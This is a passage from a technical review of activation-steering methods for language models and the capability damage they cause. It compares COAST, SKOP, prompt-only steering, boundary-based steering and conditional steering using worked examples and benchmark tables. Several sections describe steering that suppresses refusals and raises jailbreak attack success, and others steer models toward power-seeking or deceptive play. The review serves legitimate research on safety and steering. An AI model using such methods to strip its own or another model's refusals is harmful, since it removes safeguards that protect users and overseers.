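Li and Kasneci cite earlier work in which overlap predicted damage. The higher the cosine between a steering vector and a model's refusal direction, the more the vector changed the model's resistance to harmful requests. Ong and colleagues found that the size of a side effect depended mostly on the affected behavior, while the steered behavior mainly influenced whether the affected one increased or decreased. This complicates the earlier account, because if overlap alone determined the damage, its size should depend on both behaviors. Some behaviors may be easy to disturb with almost any vector, which would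 be a reason to protect the same directions whatever the vector is.

### Minimizing collateral damage

COAST, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in May 2026, protects directions according to how much ordinary text uses them. Let h be the original activation and x the steered one. Along a feature direction f, steering changes the activation by f · (x − h). Nguyen and colleagues define collateral damage as the average square of this change over all features other than the target:

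average of (f · (x − h))² = (x − h)ᵀS(x − h), where S = average of ffᵀ

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features. A sparse autoencoder could supply an approximate list, but each steered layer would require training a separate autoencoder, and a simple sum over the features would ignore which ones occur together. Nguyen and colleagues instead use the second-moment matrix of the activations, which they estimate from 100,000 tokens of web text. AlphaSteer uses the same kind of matrix to find its null space.

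They minimize this cost under two constraints. The steered activation must keep its original length, which they set to 1 in the calculation, and its cosine with the target direction d must equal a chosen value α. In three dimensions, the points that satisfy both constraints form a circle, like a line of latitude on a globe with d at the pole.

Plain rotation turns h straight toward d and stops at this latitude. COAST starts from the same point and then moves along the latitude to reduce the cost:

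1. Compute the gradient 2S(x − h), which points in the direction of the fastest increase in cost.
2. Remove its components along x and d, so that a small step changes neither the length nor the cosine.
3. Move in the opposite direction, following the curve of the latitude.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that this process minimizes the objective if the steps are small enough. If S weights all directions equally, plain rotation is already the best edit.

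Take an example with d = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 1, 0) and α = 0.6. Let S have ones on its diagonal, −0.5 between axes 1 and 3, and zeros elsewhere. Plain rotation gives x = (0.6, 0.8, 0), a change of (0.6, −0.2, 0), which costs 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. Every allowed point has the form (0.6, 0.8 cos t, 0.8 sin t), and its cost is

2 − 1.6 cos t − 0.48 sin t

The minimum is at tan t = 0.3, where the cost is 2 − √2.7904 ≈ 0.33.

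| Edit with a cosine of 0.6 | Steered activation | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector addition | (0.75, 1, 0) | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Plain rotation | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1 | 0.40 |
| Lowest-cost edit | (0.6, 0.77, 0.23) | 1 | 0.33 |

The −0.5 means that ordinary activations tend to have opposite signs on axes 1 and 3. Steering has to increase the value on axis 1. Slightly increasing the value on axis 3 as well turns the edit toward a combination that is less common in ordinary activations.

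Heavily used directions may not deserve more protection. When statisticians judge how unusual a change is, they often give more weight to shifts along directions in which the data rarely vary. By that standard, COAST favors edits that produce activations unlike any the later layers received in training. Unlike the Fisher matrix in CANS, neither COAST's weighting nor the statisticians' measures how the model's output responds to a change.

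Nguyen and colleagues support their weighting by showing that accuracy fell as their measure of collateral damage rose on six tests with Qwen2.5-14B, with correlations stronger than −0.9. But they got these data points by varying the steering strength, and a stronger edit both raises the measure and lowers accuracy. The unweighted squared length of the edit might correlate just as well.

### Better than addition, about equal to rotation

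The experiments steered four chat models to suppress refusal and measured how often this succeeded. They also measured general ability as the average accuracy on six benchmarks of about 100 questions each, including versions of MMLU and GSM8K. When the two methods suppressed refusal equally often, models steered with COAST were up to 20 percentage points more accurate on these benchmarks than models steered with vector addition.

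COAST's advantage over plain rotation is far smaller. Each cell below lists plain rotation first and COAST second, with figures averaged over a range of steering strengths.

| Model | Refusal suppressed (%) | Perplexity | Average accuracy (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.67 / 52.13 | 6.60 / 6.53 | 65.95 / 65.70 | 67.65 / 68.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.68 / 54.76 | 5.67 / 5.56 | 60.10 / 60.43 | 60.29 / 62.57 |
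| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.64 / 6.93 | 2.81 / 2.80 | 71.41 / 71.39 | 61.74 / 62.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.28 / 19.48 | 2.15 / 2.15 | 71.88 / 72.17 | 83.39 / 85.21 |

COAST and plain rotation differ in average accuracy by at most a third of a point, and plain rotation is slightly ahead on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. COAST does better on GSM8K with all four models, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. This is consistent with written reasoning being the most sensitive test, but there were so few questions that the difference could easily be chance.

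Part of the reason may be that Nguyen and colleagues divided S by its largest eigenvalue and then, to save time, took only one step along the latitude. In the three-dimensional example, one step lowers the objective from 0.40 to 0.35, which is most of the possible improvement. But in a real model the eigenvalues fall steeply, so nearly all of them are close to zero after the division, and a single step can correct the edit only along the few most heavily used directions. Nguyen and colleagues also derive a slower method that finds the exact optimum, and running it would show whether the weighting can give better results.

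### How much of the gain comes from preserving length

Plain rotation does about as well as COAST, so the weighting can't explain most of the 20-point advantage over vector addition. The advantage could come from rotation keeping the activation's length, but it could also come from the adaptive target that Nguyen and colleagues gave both rotation methods. They moved each activation to a cosine of α times the size of its original cosine with d, rather than moving every activation to the same cosine α. An activation with no component along d therefore stayed as it was, and none ended up with a larger component than it started with. Vector addition pushed equally hard on every token.

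The adaptive target probably explains more of the gain than restoring the activation's length does. If an activation has a cosine of 0.3 with d, removing its entire component along d shortens it by less than 5%, so there is little length to restore. Nguyen and colleagues did not test vector addition with the same adaptive target, which would settle this.

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested the role of length on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first checked whether the models represent concepts such as sentiment and toxicity in an activation's direction or in its length. Simple classifiers given only the direction identified these concepts almost as well as classifiers given the whole activation, while those given only the length did little better than guessing.

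They then rotated activations to a fixed cosine with the target direction and varied only the length. For strong steering (a cosine of 0.7), making the activation 20% longer gave the lowest perplexity in every test split. Compared with keeping the original length, this reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and barely changed the target effect. The best increase may be larger, since 20% was the most they tried.

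This result suggests that COAST's gain doesn't come from strictly preserving activation length, but the two studies steered at different points in the model. Aparin and Gaintseva edited the residual stream, which the next layer rescales before using it. Nguyen and colleagues edited activations just after that rescaling, where a change in length passes directly into the attention and feedforward parts, so length could matter more there.

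*Selective Steering* (2026) seems to support length preservation more strongly, though its evidence concerns the target effect rather than damage. It examines Angular Steering, one of the methods that Nguyen and colleagues compared with COAST. *Angular Steering* (2025) describes the method as rotating activations within a fixed plane and leaving all directions perpendicular to that plane unchanged. This protects other features only if they are nearly perpendicular to the plane. *Selective Steering* reports that the method's formula doesn't preserve length. Using a length-preserving formula at the same layers and angle raised the rate of suppressed refusal on Qwen2.5-3B from under 3% to 84.6%. Much of COAST's lead of up to 30 points over Angular Steering may therefore come from this fault in Angular Steering.

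### How steering diverts attention

COAST treats damage geometrically, without accounting for what the disturbed directions do. *Don't Lose Focus*, also from May 2026, describes a specific mechanism by which steering causes damage. Its method, SKOP (Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections), applies to vectors added inside attention rather than to the residual stream.

Each layer's attention consists of many heads that work in parallel. In each head, the current token i has a query vector q_i, and every token j it can read from has a key vector k_j. The head scores each token by

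s_ij = q_i · k_j / √m

where m is the number of dimensions in the head. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and these weights determine how much information the head takes from each token.

Query steering adds λr to the query, where r is a steering vector for that head and λ is the steering strength. The new score is

(q_i + λr) · k_j / √m = s_ij + λ(r · k_j)/√m

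Softmax ignores any amount that is the same for every token, so only differences matter. Between tokens a and b, steering changes the gap in scores by

λ r · (k_a − k_b)/√m

An attention head usually relies on few tokens. In a context of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of the attention. The researchers call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B toward power-seeking, the focus tokens' share of attention fell by at least 10 percentage points in 31% of the cases they measured, where a case is one head at one generated token.

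Steering can make a model claim that information is missing when the prompt contains it. One arithmetic problem gave the price of a pizza delivery as $15 and asked for the total with a tip. The steered model replied that it couldn't solve the problem because the cost of the pizza wasn't provided. On 100 GSM8K problems, steering lowered accuracy from 75% to 53%, and 11% of all answers wrongly claimed that information was missing, so these errors account for at most half of the 22-point loss.

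### Why removing all of the diversion removes the steering

Query steering affects the model only through the attention weights. Choosing r so that r · k_j is the same for every token leaves those weights unchanged, which prevents damage to unrelated behavior but also removes the steering effect.

An approximate version also fails. The researchers found the directions in which keys vary most on ordinary tasks and removed them from the steering vector, much as AlphaSteer protects the directions that ordinary activations use. Removing directions that accounted for only 20% of the variation eliminated most of the steering effect. Steering relies largely on the same directions that ordinary tasks use.

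SKOP therefore prevents only shifts between focus tokens and tail tokens. The researchers ran 4,000 ordinary examples through the unsteered model, including mathematics problems, instructions and reading comprehension. For each head, they collected the differences between focus keys and tail keys, and computed their second-moment matrix:

D = average of (k_a − k_b)(k_a − k_b)ᵀ, with a in the focus set and b in the tail

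The average squared change in the gap between focus and tail scores is then λ²rᵀDr/m. To reduce it, they take the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, enough to cover 90% of the total, as the columns of a matrix U. They then replace r with

r′ = r − UUᵀr

They make this replacement only in the 20% of heads where rᵀDr/‖r‖² is largest. The other heads keep the original vector.

In an invented example, a head has two focus tokens with keys (3, 1) and (3, −1), and one tail token with key (0, 0). The query is (1, 0) and the steering vector is (−1, 1), with λ = 1 and the factor √m left out. The differences between focus and tail keys are (3, 1) and (3, −1), so D is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. The first axis accounts for 90% of their sum. Removing the steering vector's component along that axis leaves r′ = (0, 1).

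| Query | Focus token 1 | Focus token 2 | Tail token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, (1, 0) | 48.8% | 48.8% | 2.4% |
| Original vector, (0, 1) | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% |
| SKOP, (1, 1) | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |

The original vector moves a quarter of the attention to a token the task doesn't need. With SKOP, almost none goes there, but the first focus token still gets 7.4 times as much attention as the second, the same ratio as with the original vector. Preventing every shift in attention would require removing both axes from the vector, which would reduce it to zero.

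### What SKOP preserved

The researchers tested SKOP on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-9B. A judge model scored power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility from 1 to 4, and TruthfulQA measured whether answers were both true and informative. Each table cell shows the results for the unsteered model, original query steering and SKOP, in that order.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.83 / 2.55 / 2.51 | 1.62 / 1.93 / 2.25 |
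| Wealth-seeking | 1.71 / 2.06 / 2.10 | 1.56 / 1.86 / 1.93 |
| Corrigibility | 1.94 / 3.22 / 3.19 | 1.56 / 2.66 / 2.72 |
| TruthfulQA (%) | 46.1 / 66.1 / 65.9 | 67.5 / 75.7 / 74.8 |
| IFBench, following instructions (%) | 26.2 / 11.5 / 25.0 | 19.8 / 10.5 / 18.0 |
| ARC, science questions (%) | 66.3 / 34.2 / 65.0 | 59.0 / 31.8 / 56.5 |
| HellaSwag, common sense (%) | 70.5 / 38.3 / 65.2 | 70.2 / 36.6 / 59.0 |
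| GSM8K (%) | 75.2 / 22.5 / 66.6 | 79.0 / 20.4 / 66.4 |

*Don't Lose Focus* summarizes its result as a five to seven times smaller loss of general ability, with over 95% of the steering effect retained. Averaged over the four ability tests, original steering lowers Llama's score by 32.9 points and SKOP lowers it by 4.1, a factor of eight. The two methods' target scores on Llama are close enough to make this a good comparison at equal steering strength. On Gemma, the losses are 32.2 and 7.0 points, a factor of 4.6.

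The table makes retention on Gemma look more certain than it is. In a separate test of power-seeking, original steering scored 2.61, compared with 1.93 in the table, while SKOP scored 2.25 in both. In that test, SKOP kept only 64% of original steering's increase over the unsteered score of 1.62.

SKOP also looks better because the unmodified steering it was compared with did unusually large damage. The researchers applied every method at all layers and chose the strength with the greatest target effect. An ordinary difference-in-means vector applied this way reduced Llama's GSM8K score from 75.2% to 14.0%. Li and Kasneci added similar vectors to the same model at a single layer and lost at most 6.8 points on GSM8K, less than the 8.6 points lost with SKOP. The two studies measured target effects on different scales, so it isn't clear which approach would do less damage for the same effect.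 SKOP clearly reduced the damage from one aggressive form of steering, but that form may not be the best starting point.

The evidence for the mechanism itself is better. SKOP's projection also shortens the steering vectors, which would reduce damage on its own, so the researchers tested the original vectors shortened to the same length, with their direction unchanged. These scored about the same as SKOP on TruthfulQA (64.5% and 64.1%), but average accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K was 36.4% with the shortened vectors and 62.6% with SKOP, compared with 72.9% without steering. The direction of the edit therefore matters, not only its size.

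They also split the vector into the part SKOP keeps and the part it removes, and applied each part separately to only the 20% of heads most at risk.

| Vector applied | TruthfulQA (%) | Ability (%) | Cases where focus tokens lost at least 10 points of attention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 | – |
| Whole vector | 54.5 | 43.8 | 48.2 |
| Part that SKOP keeps | 53.5 | 66.9 | 11.8 |
| Part that SKOP removes | 47.8 | 54.5 | 33.4 |
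| Removed part, lengthened to match the kept part | 52.3 | 28.2 | 56.5 |

The part of the vector that SKOP keeps produced 88% of the gain on TruthfulQA and 21% of the loss of ability. When the researchers scaled the removed part up to the same length as the kept part, the target effect was nearly as large, but the damage was about seven times greater. This is some of the strongest evidence for the overlap account, because the damage came mainly from the directions that the account had predicted would cause it.

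Ability was 56.6% with no steering in the high-risk heads and the original steering in the rest. Adding SKOP's vectors to the high-risk heads raised it to 62.6%, which is harder to explain because steering more heads should, if anything, do more damage. These experiments used only 100 questions from GSM8K, so noise could explain part of the difference.

SKOP should help most when a task depends on a few tokens in a long text, and a retrieval test supports this. Llama had to find a piece of information hidden in a long document while being steered to put its answers in quotation marks. With 2,000 tokens of context, it retrieved the information 99.5% of the time under both original steering and SKOP, and it followed the format about equally often. With 16,000 tokens, it retrieved the information 72.6% of the time under original steering and 88.2% under SKOP, compared with 97.8% without steering.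 At that length, it followed the format 36.4% of the time under original steering and 71.6% under SKOP.

SKOP's results depend on which ordinary examples it uses, but it beats original steering with every set tested. On Llama, average ability was 55.5% with the mixed set, 52.4% with instructions alone and 42.7% with reading comprehension alone, compared with 26.6% for original steering.

SKOP can preserve accuracy on GSM8K while changing answers in ways the score doesn't measure. When steered toward power-seeking with SKOP, the model solved the pizza problem correctly and then added that precise financial habits help build influence and wealth. An operator who wants the trait to appear everywhere might accept this.

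### Removing a direction that weakens refusals

SKOP looks for harmful directions in the keys that ordinary tasks use. Li and Kasneci instead use an optimizer to find the harmful direction, with the constraints on refusals and target effect described earlier. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, they claim that the part of a vector that weakens refusals is distinct from the part that produces the target behavior.

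The vectors kept most of their target effect after the removal. Averaged over three behaviors and both signs of the vector, the corrected vectors had 104.9% of the original effect on Qwen2.5-7B, 112.6% on Llama-3.1-8B and 87.6% on Qwen2.5-14B. Li and Kasneci suggest that the harmful component partly competes with the useful one, which would explain the figures above 100%. A simpler explanation is that they stretch the corrected vector back to its original length, which also enlarges whatever useful component remains.

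Their tests of the constraints show that the separation is incomplete. The table gives the changes from the unsteered Llama-3.1-8B when the model is steered toward corrigibility, which is scored from 0 to 10.

| Vector | Attack success (points) | Target behavior | Harmless requests refused (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +18.35 | +1.68 | −1.80 |
| Corrected, both constraints | +1.57 | +1.75 | −1.80 |
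| Without the limit on false refusals | +0.21 | +1.50 | +13.20 |
| Without the limit on lost target effect | −0.67 | −1.34 | +9.80 |
| Without either limit | −0.70 | −4.15 | +50.43 |

Without these limits, the optimizer finds a direction whose removal makes the model refuse far too much. Even with the limits, removing the direction seems to do more than undo the damage. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding the corrected vector lowered the success of one automated attack by 19.2 points from the unsteered level, and subtracting it lowered success by 31.8 points. If the vector had only lost its harmful component, the attack's success would have stayed at the unsteered level.

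Removing one direction was enough in these tests. For power-seeking on Qwen2.5-7B, removing two directions reduced attacks slightly further but more than halved the target effect, and removing four or eight did not help further. The directions for different behaviors were related, with cosines between 0.24 and 0.84, but not interchangeable. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions for their three main behaviors and removed the average from a sycophancy vector that had raised attack success by 10.6 points. This reduced the increase to 4.7 points, whereas removing a direction optimized for that vector brought attack success 5.5 points below the unsteered level. Each new vector therefore needs its own optimization, which takes about 90 minutes on one GPU for a model of this size.

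The correction did not reduce the damage to arithmetic. On Llama-3.1-8B, the three original vectors lowered GSM8K accuracy by an average of 6.1 points, and the corrected ones lowered it by 6.7. Results on MMLU, instruction following and factual questions were mixed, and most differences were small. The directions that weaken refusals evidently differ from those that disrupt calculation, so protecting one ability does not necessarily protect another.

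## Steering fewer tokens or only some inputs

Leaving most activations unedited avoids the need to find and protect the directions that ordinary tasks use. Adding a vector to every token of a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer makes 1,500 edits. If a handful of edits can produce the same behavior, where and how often the vector is added may matter more than whether it contains unrelated concepts. One earlier result suggests this, since removing unrelated concepts from difference-in-means vectors did not improve the quality of the text.

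### Steering four prompt tokens

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) add a vector to only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, a method they call Prompt-Only Steering Vector (PrOSV). This changes what the model caches for those tokens, and the change reaches the answer only through attention.

Bao and colleagues train a vector for each concept on 72 instructions, each paired with an answer that works the concept in. Earlier methods trained only the direction v, then generated hundreds of answers at different strengths to choose k. PrOSV trains both together. The difficulty is that k and v multiply each other, so one training step changes the added vector by

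Δ(kv) = Δk·v + k·Δv + Δk·Δv

If the learning rate of k or v is too high, the product can explode, and if the rates are too low, it barely changes. Bao and colleagues work out how each term grows with the number of dimensions n, and require all three to stay the same size as n increases. The last term stays the same size only if the learning rates of k and v are inversely proportional. They therefore set the learning rate to a multiple of √n for k and of 1/√n for v. With 4,096 dimensions, √n is 64. The multiples need tuning once for each model and layer, instead of for each vector.

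On Qwen2.5-32B, joint training raised the AxBench score of vectors added to every token from 0.798 to 0.919. Restricting the edit to four prompt tokens raised it further, to 1.049, close to the 1.060 for prompting. In a smaller test with ten concepts, steering the whole prompt (13 tokens on average) put the concept into the answers more strongly than steering four tokens did, but the overall score was 0.88, compared with 1.16 for four tokens. The extra edits therefore did harm even though none of them were made to the answer tokens.

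The capability tests used tinyMMLU and tinyGSM8K, shortened versions of MMLU and GSM8K, and the results are averaged over 50 concepts. The concept score below, from 0 to 2, measures how well the model worked the concept into its tinyGSM8K answers.

| Model and method | Concept score | tinyGSM8K (%) | tinyMMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, unsteered | – | 79.0 | 54.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, prompting | 1.12 | 61.0 | 53.7 |
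| Gemma-2-2B, every token | 1.18 | 10.7 | 41.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, four prompt tokens | 0.33 | 50.5 | 52.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, unsteered | – | 93.0 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, prompting | 1.33 | 88.6 | 62.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, every token | 0.96 | 8.6 | 54.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, four prompt tokens | 0.51 | 68.4 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, unsteered | – | 97.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompting | 1.55 | 93.4 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, every token | 1.02 | 6.6 | 41.1 |
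| Qwen2.5-32B, four prompt tokens | 1.02 | 78.2 | 58.4 |

The Qwen results compare the two kinds of steering well at matched strength, because both had the same concept score. Steering every token almost eliminated the model's ability to solve arithmetic problems, while steering four tokens lowered its accuracy by 19 points. Training the vectors on preferences between answers gave nearly the same accuracies, 6.9% when steering every token and 79.2% when steering four.

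On the Gemma models, prompt-only steering had a much weaker effect, so its smaller losses there don't show a better trade-off. The tinyGSM8K prompts contain five worked examples and are about 1,000 tokens long, and four edits seem to have little effect on a prompt of that length in a smaller model. On the short AxBench prompts, the same vectors scored slightly higher than vectors added to every token.

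On all three models, prompting produced a stronger concept effect than prompt-only steering and smaller losses on both benchmarks. Part of the arithmetic loss comes from the scoring. A model steered toward programming concepts sometimes wrote a correct Python program instead of working out the number, and Bao and colleagues counted this as wrong.

### Would a lower strength do as well?

Bao and colleagues tested whether the full-sequence vectors were simply too strong by reducing their strength to 80% and 50%. They measured the steering effect on prompts that told the model to avoid the concept, using the overall AxBench score, which also reflects fluency and whether the answer follows the instruction. The results for Qwen2.5-32B were as follows.

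| Method | Score when told to avoid the concept | tinyGSM8K (%) | tinyMMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token, full strength | 0.914 | 6.6 | 41.1 |
| Every token, 80% | 0.665 | 32.7 | 51.5 |
| Every token, 50% | 0.149 | 82.0 | 62.7 |
| Four prompt tokens | 0.707 | 78.2 | 58.4 |
| Prompting | 0.125 | 93.4 | 63.8 |

At 80% strength, full-sequence steering was worse than prompt-only steering on all three measures. At half strength it preserved slightly more ability, but almost none of the effect remained. Lowering the strength therefore didn't remove the trade-off, at least when the prompt opposes the steering. Half strength may keep more of its effect on ordinary prompts. The table also shows an advantage of steering over prompting, since a contrary instruction easily overrides a steering prompt.

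These results favor steering fewer tokens, but they don't show that an ordinary vector is harmless when applied to only a few. Training found quite different directions for the same concept depending on whether it steered only the prompt or the full sequence, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.25. Bao and colleagues conclude that one can't simply take a difference-in-means vector and apply it to four tokens.

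A case study with one concept and one request, for a cake recipe, suggests why prompt-only steering does less damage. On Gemma-2-2B, the full-sequence vector shifted attention from the words of the request to the start-of-text marker, while the prompt-only vector left the attention pattern mostly intact. This fits the finding in *Don't Lose Focus* that steering can divert attention from the tokens a task needs, though one request is very little evidence.

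### Steering only tokens on the wrong side of a boundary

Prompt-only steering fixes the positions of the edits in advance. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, instead check each token's activation and edit it only if it looks misaligned. They train a logistic regression to separate average activations on honest answers from those on dishonest ones. The classifier supplies both a direction v of length 1 and a boundary m along it. For a token with activation h, let ρ = h · v be its position along that direction. If ρ is at least m, the activation stays as it is. Otherwise, Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) applies

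h → h + (s − ρ)v

which moves the token to a fixed target s. The target is the average position of honest answers plus a chosen number of standard deviations. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) reflects the token across the boundary instead:

h → h + 2α(m − ρ)v

With α = 1, the token moves from the wrong side of the boundary to the same distance on the correct side. In an invented example, the boundary is at 0, StTP's target is 4, and the comparison is a fixed vector of length 4.

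| Token's position | Shift from fixed vector | Shift from StTP | Shift from StMP, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 4 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| −2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Both methods leave the first token unchanged. The second barely crosses the boundary, and StTP changes it a lot while StMP hardly changes it.

Herbster and colleagues used system prompts that told Llama-3.3-70B to conceal its mistakes or to dismiss users' feelings, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. With a benign system prompt and no steering, Llama scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion.

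| Target and method | Trait | Coherence | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, unsteered | 24 | 94 | 82.2 |
| Honesty, fixed vector | 75 | 89 | about 69 |
| Honesty, StTP | 77 | 87 | 65.8 |
| Honesty, StMP | 62 | 89 | 78.9 |
| Compassion, unsteered | 25 | 88 | 82.2 |
| Compassion, fixed vector | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| Compassion, StTP | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
| Compassion, StMP | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |

StMP preserved MMLU best, but it restored less of each trait than the fixed vector, so part of its advantage may come from weaker steering. The comparison is cleaner for compassion on Qwen3.6-27B, where StTP and StMP scored 77 and 78 against the fixed vector's 71. Both stayed within about 2.5 MMLU points of the unsteered model, while the fixed vector lowered MMLU noticeably.

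A third test, on abusive answers, gave a similar result. On Llama, the fixed vector, StTP and StMP raised the non-toxicity score from 20 to 85, 83 and 79 respectively. At the strength where the fixed vector scored 85, a judge preferred its answers to the unsteered model's on only 6% of ordinary instructions, where 50% would mean no loss. StTP and StMP stayed between 44% and 53% at every strength. The two measurements used different layers (26 and 29), but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

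StTP lost 16 points on MMLU when steering Llama toward honesty, which shows how a learned boundary can fail. The classifier was trained on honest and dishonest answers but no neutral text, so its training didn't determine where neutral text would fall relative to the boundary. On Llama, many neutral tokens landed near or below the boundary, and StTP pushed them all the way to its target. StMP made only small changes to the tokens near the boundary. On Qwen, StTP lost 0.6 points when steering toward honesty, so the problem depends on the model. Checking where neutral prompts fall before deployment would probably catch it.

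This loss also affects how to interpret the paper's results for *Among Us*, a game in which impostors must lie to the other players. Steering Llama's impostors toward honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. Herbster and colleagues attribute the increase to honesty because, they say, neither method measurably reduces capability. But StTP did reduce it here, so some of its impostors' defeats may be due to worse play, and the StMP result is better evidence that honesty made the impostors lose.

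Selective steering seems to help more as conversations get longer. Over ten turns of compassion steering, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% with the fixed vector but stayed level with StMP. All three methods needed to steer the prompt as well as the answer. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the answer, honesty reached 38 to 42 instead of 62 to 77. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instructions before the model starts writing.

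### Steering only some inputs

Many behaviors call for steering on only a few requests. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method, CAST, that checks the input before adding anything. It uses a second vector c, the condition vector, which represents a kind of input such as harmful requests. The steering rule is

h → h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · kv

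proj_c h is the part of the activation h that lies along c, and sim is the cosine similarity between that part and h. The function f is 1 if the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. A search over training examples picks the layer, the threshold and the side. On Hermes 2 Pro, for example, CAST checks layer 7 and steers if the similarity is below 0.048. Once the condition holds, CAST applies the steering vector at every later step.

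With a refusal vector, CAST raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts, but only from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. Qwen 1.5 Chat's rates rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts and from zero to 2.2% on harmless ones. Lee and colleagues also combined conditions, for example to make a model refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions. Reversing the comparison makes a model refuse everything outside one topic. This worked better for distinctive topics, such as hate speech, than for topics that resemble others, such as legal questions.

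Later methods use the check to set the strength or direction of steering. In DSAS, by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, a trained classifier scales the strength continuously, so a doubtful input gets a weaker edit. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) aims to stop models from judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. It uses the check to choose the sign of the vector, steering one way if the activations suggest a valid argument and the other way if they suggest an invalid one. This raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by up to 15 points. But checking whether the argument seems valid is nearly the same as answering the question, so much of the gain may come from the classifier.

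Conditioning on the input improves the trade-off between steering and side effects when methods are compared at equal steering effect. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) steered two small models away from toxic text with and without a check on the input. At equal toxicity, models steered with CAST or DSAS, which both check the input, had lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than models steered on every input.

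### What a wrong classification costs

If the check misses a harmful request, the model answers it without steering, and if it flags an ordinary request, the full vector is applied. Average damage on ordinary inputs is therefore roughly the false-alarm rate times the damage from unconditional steering. Both errors have appeared in earlier comparisons. CAST flagged mathematics problems as harmful in AlphaSteer's tests, and steering barely reduced jailbreaks with the safety classifier that Stickland and colleagues tried.

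*REACT* (2026) explicitly limits false alarms. It takes an activation from after the model has begun reasoning about the request and measures how far it lies along the difference between the average activations for harmful and benign requests. The threshold is chosen to catch the most harmful prompts while flagging at most 5% of the benign prompts in the development set. That set has only 90 benign prompts, so the limit allows four false alarms, and the true false-alarm rate could easily be above 5%.

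Even if a check really does flag only 5% of ordinary requests, that may be too many when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the check catches 90% of them while flagging 5% of the rest. Steering is then applied to 90 harmful requests and 495 ordinary ones, so about 85% of the steered requests didn't need it.

The error rate can also change sharply when harmless prompts come in an unfamiliar format. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested whether such checks detect harm or merely the format of a jailbreak. On one model, the check flagged every harmless prompt written in a jailbreak format. Adding such prompts to the training data fixed this at one point in the network, but at another the check still flagged all of them. A low false-alarm rate on everyday requests is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low for requests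 in other formats.

### Damage where steering still fires

Fereidouni and colleagues object that CAST and DSAS choose when to steer but leave the edit itself unchanged. When either method steers, it applies the whole vector, with whatever damage that causes. How much this matters depends on the behavior. If the right answer is a refusal, it doesn't matter if the model is worse at arithmetic in that reply. It matters more when steering for honesty or against toxicity, because the user still wants a useful answer.

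GAPS selects which individual numbers in an activation to change. It first excludes those whose values don't clearly differ between toxic and non-toxic examples. Then, for each token, it changes a remaining number only if its current value is more likely under the toxic distribution than the non-toxic one, assuming both are bell curves. If a number averages 1 on toxic text and 0 on other text, with equal spread, GAPS changes it at 0.8 but not at 0.2.

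The table shows the lowest share of toxic continuations each method reached while keeping perplexity within 5% of the unsteered model's and keeping the average probability of the right MMLU answer within 3%.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B (%) | Qwen3-1.7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52 | 6.42 |
| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 |
| CAST + GAPS | 2.14 | 2.12 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 |
| DSAS + GAPS | 0.48 | 2.32 |

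Every method has the same damage limit, so these gains don't come from stronger steering. But they don't fully answer the objection, because perplexity on Wikipedia and accuracy on MMLU measure damage on text where the check should not fire. If CAST's check never fired on that text, GAPS could not change CAST's scores. The results show that false alarms do less harm when the edit is smaller, but they provide little evidence about the quality of answers that needed steering.

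*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) similarly argues for editing only the most informative numbers in an activation. Its method multiplies each of these numbers instead of adding a constant, so the size of the edit scales with the number.

In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapt the direction of the edit rather than its size, and they measure the steered answers themselves. They argue that truthful answers come in several kinds, such as confident statements, careful hedges and refusals, and that a single average direction may push every answer toward one kind. IDEEA sorts the activations of true and false answers into two to six clusters each. It pairs the clusters so that the directions from false to true are as similar as possible, then uses the direction that best fits the current activation.

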